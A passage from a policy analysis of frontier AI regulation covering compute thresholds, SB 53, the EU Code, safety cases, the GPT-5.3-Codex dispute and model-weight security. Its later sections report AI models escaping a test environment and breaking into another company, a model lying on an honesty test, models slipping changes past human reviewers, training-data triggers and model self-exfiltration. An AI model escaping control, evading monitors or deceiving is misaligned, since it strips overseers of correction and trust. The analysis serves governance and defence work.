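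France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In October 2025, the Commission's research arm published six studies, including work on compute thresholds and on a model's reach as a criterion (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). As of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold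 a looming test*, 2026).

Covering a model unnecessarily is a less serious error than missing a dangerous one. The Commission reads "most advanced models" as a moving standard, so a developer whose model has fallen behind can try to rebut the presumption, though this takes paperwork and officials' time. A dangerous model below the line is not subject to the stricter duties until the Commission notices it.

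The EU and California both count the computation used for reinforcement learning, but an estimate based only on a model's training text leaves it out. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's reasoning or coding more than the same number of operations used to train it on more text, so two models with equal totals may differ widely in ability. It can come late in training, and Cooley points out that further training could push a model over the US threshold even if the original run did not.

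Compute used to run a model does not count toward a training threshold. Many models solve harder problems if they write out longer reasoning or make many attempts and keep the best one, so a developer or customer can get more out of a model without training it further. Lawmakers would struggle to include this compute in the threshold, because the same model may use little of it for one customer and a great deal for another. Capability tests can account for it if the testers use as much compute to run the model as a determined user would.

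Distillation can put a capable model far below the EU's compute threshold. A model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eighth of the threshold. If a parent model with 500 billion parameters generated a tenth of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, this would add about 10^24 FLOP, and the total would still be less than a quarter of the threshold. The Commission does not require the developer to count the parent's training compute. New York's original clause addressed this gap, but the amendment dropped the clause. There was a case for dropping it, because it would also have covered distilled models much weaker than their parents, but the state did not replace it with a capability test.

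Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a developer if, as a rough test, it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the first worked case, that means more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently so large. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could take far less compute and raise the risk far more. But the one-third figure is only indicative of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission has some room to act on a small but dangerous modification.

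Read literally, California's definitions leave a gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model because the total exceeds 10^26. But a person is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross that threshold, and neither company has. The model is therefore covered, but nobody has duties for it. A court might instead attribute the whole total to the second company.

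### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many of these problems arise because coverage is decided model by model. One alternative is to regulate companies instead. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions "developer-focused governance" when discussing the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Under this approach, the rules would apply to a developer once its revenue, or its yearly spending on AI research and computing, passed a certain level. Its duties would cover all its work on advanced models, including distilled models, internal experiments and compute used at run time.

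The main argument for a company test is that much of the danger depends on how a company behaves. Its security, the access it gives staff and its managers' willingness to delay a release carry over from one model to the next. The test also removes the incentive to keep a training run just under a threshold, and lawmakers can use company accounts to identify which companies the rules cover.

If the rules covered companies according to their spending or revenue, a small company with an efficient method, or with a larger company's published weights, could build a dangerous model without being covered. Spending is also hard to define. A cloud company buys chips for its customers as well as for its own research, and a retailer may spend heavily on software that recommends products. Excluding the retailer would require a test based on the kind of models it builds, in addition to the test based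 on spending. A fast-growing developer's revenue also lags behind its models' abilities.

A company test would cover the period that matters most if dangerous abilities appear first at the biggest spenders and take years to reach cheaper imitations of their models. If the abilities spread within months, the test would miss most of the developers who have them. It looks stronger to combine both tests, by applying security and staff rules to the whole company and testing duties to each capable model, whoever trains it. SB 53 does this in part, since a large developer's framework applies to all its frontier models, but even the richest company stays outside the act until it starts training a model above the compute threshold.

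### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define the models they cover by their training, so they can apply to a model that hasn't been released. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use and explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". Neither act defines "extensively". Both acts call for summaries of internal risk assessments every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state, but in New York the regulator must agree to it.

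The EU's rules apply only if a developer places, or plans to place, the model on the EU market. Its duties start with the main training run, so they cover the period before release, when tests have already led to real break-ins. Under the European Commission's guidelines, internal use also counts as placing a model on the market if the company's products or services for outsiders depend on that use, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that answers a company's customers would probably qualify, but one that only helps to design the company's next model probably would not, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

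A developer could therefore keep its strongest model in-house, use it to train a smaller one and sell only the smaller one in Europe. The stronger model would never reach the market, and the compute used to train it would not count towards the smaller model's total. The Commission might still treat the two as a single model, because it regards later development by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle and mentions distillation in that context. In California and New York, the developer would have duties for the stronger model if training it took more than 10^26 operations.

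## Turning ethical principles into duties that can be checked

A law must also specify what the developers it covers have to do. Much of the material for these duties comes from lists of ethical principles for AI that companies, governments and campaign groups have published, most of them after 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of these documents and identified eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

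These counts overstate how much the documents agree. Some of those that call for transparency recommend that developers disclose source code, while others recommend disclosing how they use data or what a system cannot do. Data-protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, whereas private companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A company could therefore claim to support transparency by publishing a tool that explains its model's outputs, even if it refused every outside audit.

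AI ethics had settled on principles much like those of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this consensus hides political and moral disagreement. Medicine also has four things that AI development lacks: a shared aim, the patient's health, with a legal duty to put the patient's interests first; a long professional history with detailed norms; tested methods for turning principles into practice; and sanctions that include losing the licence to practise. An AI company's first duty is to its shareholders, and a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working. Mittelstadt also cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software professionals and students.

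*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague but proposes that a company's internal auditors check each system against the company's declared principles before deployment. Auditors can use even a vague principle to decide where to look, although the company chooses both the standards and the auditors. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, still found no tools or methods that closed the gap between principles and practice.

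Parts of Mittelstadt's argument are out of date. He thought stronger legal accountability unlikely in the near term, but the EU passed its AI Act five years later. He was also describing a scattered occupation with no common training, whereas a regulator of large AI projects has only a handful of companies to supervise. He himself recommended paying more attention to the ethics of organisations than to that of individual engineers. But he is still right that each step in translating a principle into a practical requirement involves a new value judgement, and that agreement on the principle does not justify the requirement.

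### From "human oversight" to a breach

A drafter might want to apply the principle that AI must remain under human oversight to a coding model that a developer uses on its own systems. The drafter would first have to decide which actions people must oversee, who will oversee them, and whether those people step in before or after an action takes effect. The table shows one possible result, with invented numbers.

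| Step | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Duty | No model may change the company's monitoring or security systems until a qualified employee has approved the change. |
| Test | Every three months, staff from another team hide 200 forbidden changes among ordinary ones. The reviewers must stop at least 198. |
| Record | The company keeps a log that the model cannot edit, showing each proposed change, the decision, the reviewer and the time spent. |
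| Responsible person | A named executive who does not run research or products signs the test results and can suspend the model's access. |
| Breach | A change took effect without approval, the company skipped a test, or the model kept its access after a failed test. |

The timing of a check matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes "asynchronous" monitoring of the coding models that OpenAI uses internally, which means that the models' actions go ahead without waiting for the check. OpenAI acknowledges that this does not protect against harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard under its own rules. Such monitoring would satisfy a duty to "monitor" the model but not the duty in the table.

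If reviewers miss a share p of forbidden changes, their chance of catching all 200 in the test is (1 − p)^200, which is about 5% when p is 1.5%. A perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The test also covers only the kinds of change that the testers thought of, and a model might hide a change better than they did.

The reviewers may be the weakest part. OpenAI tested a monitor for dangerous cybersecurity content on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 88.8% of the model responses it was meant to catch, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged belonged in that class, which is about three false alarms for every correct one. People who handle mostly false alarms all day may start approving changes by habit, and the log would still show a human approval for each one. The test in the table therefore presents reviewers with forbidden changes,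 rather than only confirming that reviewers exist.

Turning a principle into a duty that can be checked also loses part of the principle. Some people who call for human control of AI mean that the public should have a say in what companies build, and a log of approvals cannot show whether the public has that say.

### Where fairness resists measurement

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A screen that makes no mistakes passes 50 people from A and 20 from B, so the two groups have equal error rates but different pass rates. If the law requires equal pass rates and the employer still wants to pass 70 people, it must pass 35 from each group. It then turns away 15 qualified people from A and passes 15 unqualified people from B.

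An auditor can measure error rates and pass rates precisely, but cannot determine from those measurements which rates ought to be equal across groups, or whether the definition of "qualified" reflects earlier discrimination. Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested concept" whose meaning depends on people's political and philosophical beliefs. A legislature can choose a measure of fairness for one use, such as hiring. This choice is much harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know that anyone is using the model to hire people.

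Such a developer can still have narrower duties, such as testing pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, publishing the difference in scores and telling customers which languages it has not tested. Respect for rights is harder to test because most rights allow justified limits. For example, a filter that blocks bomb-making instructions restricts expression. An auditor can count the refusals, but deciding whether the restriction is proportionate takes legal judgement.

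Lawmakers may therefore write strict duties for what they can count and weak ones for the rest. The EU Code's safety chapter requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains the company's public summary for the Code, covers only cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) objected that the Code's first draft favoured catastrophic risks over more concrete ones, without clear evidence that AI models added much to the catastrophic risks. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 have weakened that objection for hacking and loss of control, but more ordinary harms still get less attention, as CDT complained.

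### Who bears the uncertainty

A fixed rule specifies exactly what a developer must do. For example, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer knows in advance how to comply, and compliance is easy to check. But if five samples reveal too little, the developer has still complied, and the public bears the consequences. Rules that name a particular test have the same weakness once models become too advanced for that test.

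SB 53 requires large developers to write a plan and follow it. Because developers choose the plan's technical content, the public bears the risk that they choose badly or leniently. A developer can also limit its own legal risk by promising little.

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic responded in this way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act. The framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. In Anthropic's favour, a company may experiment more freely with a policy it can't be taken to court over, but the law then enforces the less detailed document.

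An open standard, such as the duty of reasonable care in a US Senate draft, leaves a court or regulator to decide afterwards whether the developer did enough. The developer bears more of the uncertainty and so has a reason to do more than the minimum. But the authority has to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, which is difficult if there are only a few developers and all of them omit the same safeguard. The Code partly addresses this by requiring "state of the art" methods in several places. It defines the term as going beyond accepted best practice, so a signatory cannot meet the standard just by showing that its rivals do no more.

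Gallagher, who presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reports the writer Dean Ball's view that it may be a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher agrees that officials shouldn't write the technical standards but objects to companies writing their own. US accounting offers a third arrangement, in which an expert non-profit body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. But competition might push those bodies to be lenient, since developers would be their customers.

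Fixed rules, plans and open standards work better together. Fixed rules suit dates, logs and named people. Plans suit technical methods that will change within a year, provided that an open standard also applies, so that a regulator can reject a plan that is too weak.

### How the EU Code decides that a risk is acceptable

The EU Code combines all three. Before releasing a model, a signatory must go through these steps:

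1. It lists the large-scale risks that the model could create, adds the specific risks that the Code requires everyone to assess, and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how harm might unfold, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
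3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The signatory also adds a safety margin, in case its tests have underestimated the model or users get around the safeguards.
4. It proceeds only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

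Signatories must also run lighter tests at chosen points during development. The decision in the last step covers further development and use as well as release.

The Code does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each signatory describes and justifies its own criteria, so two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same test results while both following their plans. A fair defence of this approach is that nobody has a well-founded number to put in the law. Each signatory must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, so officials can challenge criteria they consider inappropriate. But the duty to justify criteria achieves little unless officials are willing to reject poor justifications.

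Some criteria are still undeveloped. OpenAI publishes three tiers each for cyber attacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The full version that the AI Office receives may contain more detail.

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside the company is responsible for these duties. A signatory that follows the arrangement below, adjusted for its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly.

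| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A committee of the board, or a suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Giving assurance that the arrangement works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

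The executives who gain most from a launch must manage its risks themselves, and a colleague with no product to launch can contradict them. The company must also give all of them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a risk team could not run its own tests.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for allocating responsibility, which it describes as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification. The Commission published the checklist on 28 October 2026, almost three months after enforcement began. Corporate structure can also make responsibility unclear. At OpenAI, the board of an Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and such a board may find it hard to stop a release that its parent company wants.

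### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The argument starts with one main claim, for example that a model used inside a company will not disable the company's monitoring. The developer then splits this claim into smaller ones until it has evidence for each.

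OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists claims that could support such an argument: the model cannot act on its own, it reliably follows human values or instructions, people and other AI systems would catch harmful actions in time, or the model lacks the access it would need to do harm. Any one of these would be enough if it were certain, but none is, so a developer will usually combine several. If monitoring and access controls each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts, but only if the failures are independent. A model that can get past one may also be able to get past the other, and the combined failure rate could then be close to one in 100.

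The EU Code requires something close to a safety case. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions help a regulator tell when the justification has failed. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't work alone for more than an hour. If the model later works alone for a day, the argument has failed by the developer's own account, and the Code requires an updated report.

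The main objection to safety cases is that developers write their own, and a skilled writer can make one persuasive by selecting favourable evidence. A reviewer has to look for scenarios the developer left out, which takes expertise and access to the model. Claims that a model lacks some ability are also only as reliable as the tests for that ability.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute in February 2026 tested how well a developer's own plan works as law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (unintended behaviour by the model itself) before "large-scale internal deployment" of models at that level. The entry on these safeguards adds no other condition. A neighbouring entry on the risk, however, refers to models that could escape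 OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by deploying the model without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. The model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests or in the judgement of internal experts, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the act.

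The main question was whether the duty applied at all, since OpenAI had itself written that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report the framework calls for. The Midas Project has the better argument on a plain reading of the safeguards entry. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, also found the text unambiguous. Another part of the framework gives OpenAI some support, since it lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, also adds "probably" when it describes the disputed requirement, so the company's claim of ambiguity is not absurd.

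OpenAI's inconsistent handling of doubt is harder to defend. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. But for long-range autonomy, where it admitted it had no robust test, it treated the lack of proof as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

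A clause like this would have settled most of the argument:

> Before more than 50 employees use a model with High cybersecurity capability, the company must complete a misalignment safeguards report, unless the model has stayed below the limit in a named autonomy test. If no reliable test exists, the company must treat the model as autonomous.

A checkable version of the duty includes the exception in its wording, replaces "large-scale" with a number and specifies which party any doubt counts against. A legislature could also adopt the contract-law rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, so that a developer would gain nothing from vague wording.

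A numerical limit is not enough if a developer can dispute which models it covers. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

Even with better wording, it would still have been unclear which document was binding. OpenAI identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The governance framework contains no equivalent of the disputed rule, but it is undated, so it does not show which text applied in February. Even if the Preparedness Framework was not the one SB 53 required, the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might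 still apply to it. California's Attorney General, whose state sued OpenAI later in the year, would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. Several experts argued that the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

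The wording here also left room for dispute. A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, which a single break-in may not show. It can also reach that level by carrying out a novel attack strategy against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal, which sounds closer to what happened. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review. The governance framework uses the Critical definition almost word for word for its highest cyber tier, but without an explicit instruction to halt development.

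### Ethics review boards

Gallagher notes that no independent body could resolve the February dispute before the model shipped. In medical research, an ethics committee generally must approve a study before it begins. In the United States, the rules for these committees are meant to protect study participants. Training a model usually involves no such participants, so a board for AI research would also have to consider what others could do with the results and whether the experiment itself could get out of control.

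OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has part of this role. It reviews test results and recommends whether to deploy a model, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. The group backed the judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Its members worked within the company whose product they were judging, but they could see the evidence. The independent critics outside the company could see only what OpenAI published.

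Research on codes of ethics gives some indirect evidence about what a board would need. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. If boards are similar, one that can only advise will change little, and one that can delay an experiment is more likely to affect behaviour. Mittelstadt also concedes that even medicine's legally backed standards have not entirely prevented negligence.

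A stronger board would cause delays. Developers change their models often, and a board that examined every change would soon hold up harmless work or start approving changes without reading them. It could review only experiments that meet preset criteria, such as giving a model internet access or letting it change its own monitoring.

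## Security requirements for model weights and test environments

A review board can delay an experiment only while the developer controls the model, and the developer loses that control if the model is stolen. Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one, because a thief who copies the weights does not have to pay for training, only for running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

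### What needs protecting, and from whom

Model weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets. They take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and may show up in network traffic. Most staff can also use a model without handling the weight files.

Training methods are harder to contain than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes them as spread across code, documents, experiments and people's knowledge, so that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A rival who learns a better method still has to pay for a training run, but securing the original weights does not prevent that run. According to the 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

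Passwords and access keys also need protection, because a thief can use an engineer's credentials to log in as that engineer. Some attackers may want to alter a model instead of copying it. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) warns that insiders or outsiders could poison training data so that a trigger later makes the model misbehave. Developers also have to secure test environments against intruders and prevent the models inside from escaping.

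RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for state agencies. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

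### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | RAND's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, software updates, a secure cloud provider | Achievable with existing products |
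| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews | Mostly current best practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, approval by more than one person | Requires far fewer points of entry and two independent layers of defence |
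| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, repeated attempts to extract the weights | May require changes to data centres and significant losses of productivity |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of defence | "Currently not possible"; probably requires government help |

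SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. RAND grouped them with criminal syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. A company at SL2 may therefore stop most opportunistic hackers but still be exposed to a disgruntled employee.

RAND based its security levels (SLs) on the judgement of experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Requiring SL4 by law would mean taking one side in this dispute. RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance regime or specify which level a given model needs, but a regulator can use them to ask which attackers a company's "strong security" is supposed to stop.

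### Work on the highest level since 2024

RAND warned that some measures could take years to put in place. A company that waits until its model is already dangerous would start too late. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make the highest security level available before companies need it. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

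In the draft, the most sensitive weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. The enclaves sit inside a larger network that has no connection to outside networks. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if other defences fail.

The output limit works because text takes up very little space compared with weights. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total, and the company caps outgoing data at 10 megabits per second (invented numbers). Sending out the weights would take

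t = (8 × 2 × 10^12 bits) / (10^7 bits per second) = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds

or about 18.5 days. The same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens of text per second, at roughly four bytes per token. A thief could store each parameter less precisely, shrink the file to perhaps a quarter of its size and finish in under five days. The limit therefore gives the company time to react, but only if an alarm goes off and someone responds to it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal work, and others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

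An output limit also makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues mention that the sites could exchange updates once a day on encrypted physical media, but call the idea speculative.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with items that take years to obtain, such as secure buildings and suitable chips. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a separate processor, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, and whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against a leading state.

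Companies do not publicly state which level they have reached. In a talk titled *Security*, the task force's leader estimated that most were between SL2 and SL3, while *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. If either estimate is right, a leading state agency could probably steal a frontier model through one of its standard operations. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, which shows interest in SL5 but does not mean that either company meets or endorses the standard.

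*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that no company can deal with threats from states on its own. It draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national policy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority. It also calls for public investment in security that companies cannot justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level, which is the highest.

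### What the law requires

The EU Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), divides the AI Act's duty of "adequate" cybersecurity into two steps. A signatory first defines a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers that its measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the signatory expects based on its models' current and expected capabilities. The Code does not explicitly name state agencies, so a signatory could argue that its model is not yet worth a state's effort.

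The signatory then implements measures to meet the goal. An appendix lists them, and a signatory can replace many of them with alternatives that achieve the same objective. In its report to the AI Office, it must justify each replacement and describe how far its security aligns with outside guidance. The Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance. Officials therefore have a reason to ask about RAND's five levels, but the Code does not require any particular one.

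California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders, but sets no minimum standard for those practices. Because "unreleased" describes the weights, the duty should also cover a model that customers use only through the developer's servers. The developer must follow the practices it describes, as with the rest of the framework. The developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the original for five years.

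Under SB 53, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a developer's best model and nobody had yet been killed or injured, the act would not require the developer to report the theft.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could write one document with both laws in mind. It draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR, a non-profit that studies AI risks, cautions that the example may not fully comply.

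The main US federal security duty applies to defence contractors. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to create a security framework for the AI it acquires. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, the framework covers source code, weights, and the methods and data used in development, and the department must write the requirements into its contracts. The framework will build on existing cybersecurity rules for contractors. It must prioritise the most capable systems that would most interest attackers, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. The framework covers more assets than SB 53 does, but a developer that sells nothing to the department has no duty under it.

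Another section of the same act required a security policy for the department's own systems within 180 days and a report to Congress by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

| Rule | What it demands | Type of duty | Who sets the level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Outcome | The AI Office and ultimately the courts |
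| EU Code | A security goal, and measures that meet it | Outcome and process | The signatory, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
| SB 53 | A published description that the developer must follow | Disclosure and compliance with its own plan | The developer |
| US defence act, Section 1513 | Security terms in defence contracts | Contractual requirements | The Defense Department |

### Limiting who can copy the weights

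A rule to "limit access to the weights" does not specify how many people may have access or what they may do with it. The EU Code is more specific and requires signatories to keep a register of every device and location where weights are stored, and to set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. They must explicitly authorise each person and program with access, and check these authorisations at least every six months. They must also limit how many people can reach the weights except through a protected interface, but the Code does not set a number. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to about the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

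Few employees need the weights file itself. A researcher can send a request to a program that runs the model and returns the result, without being able to copy the weights. When someone has to move the file, the system can require a colleague's approval. An output limit slows down anyone who gets around these controls.

The company needs the register, the list of authorised people, and a log of every copy and approval to show that the controls work. The log is weak evidence if the people it covers can edit it, so RAND's SL4 includes hardware protection for logs. An inspector should also search the company's storage for copies of the weights and compare the results with the register, since an employee who makes an unauthorised copy is unlikely to register it.

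For an outside test, the company could give a specialist an ordinary researcher's account and a dummy file as large as the weights. The specialist would try to move the file to a machine outside the company's control. The report would state whether this worked, how long staff took to notice and how they responded. For SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded external team with access to the system's design and code. The EU Code requires frequent red-teaming "as appropriate". It calls for outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company confident in its own staff could avoid it.

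These controls can fail when others hold copies of the weights. RAND cites the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and describes at least one of them as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time. Meta had given copies to outside researchers, and Mistral had given them to early customers. A register can record such copies, but the developer cannot control the recipient's machines.

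Unauthorised people can also use a model without copying it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. This is less serious than theft because the developer can cut off access once it finds out, but a rule that covers only copying would not apply to it.

### Vetting and monitoring insiders

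The EU Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them. These checks can reveal past offences but not whether someone will accept a bribe or give in to threats years later, so the Code also requires training in recognising insider threats and periodic tests of staff integrity. For example, a company could have someone ask an employee to break an access rule.

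The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. The highest levels involve interviews with candidates and their references, close monitoring, and restrictions after staff leave the company. Only people at the highest level may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private substitute for government security clearance, but they doubt it is enough against a leading state.

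Government vetting could help because agencies have information that employers lack. But it could also exclude capable foreign researchers and give a government influence over whom a private company employs. Close monitoring may deter employees from reporting safety problems, so rules on insider threats need a clear exception for lawful disclosures.

### Isolating test environments

The EU Code also counts models among possible insider threats. It requires "sandboxes around models", such as virtual machines that separate a model's code from other systems, to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company. The SL5 draft has AI models run their research experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, but leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions.

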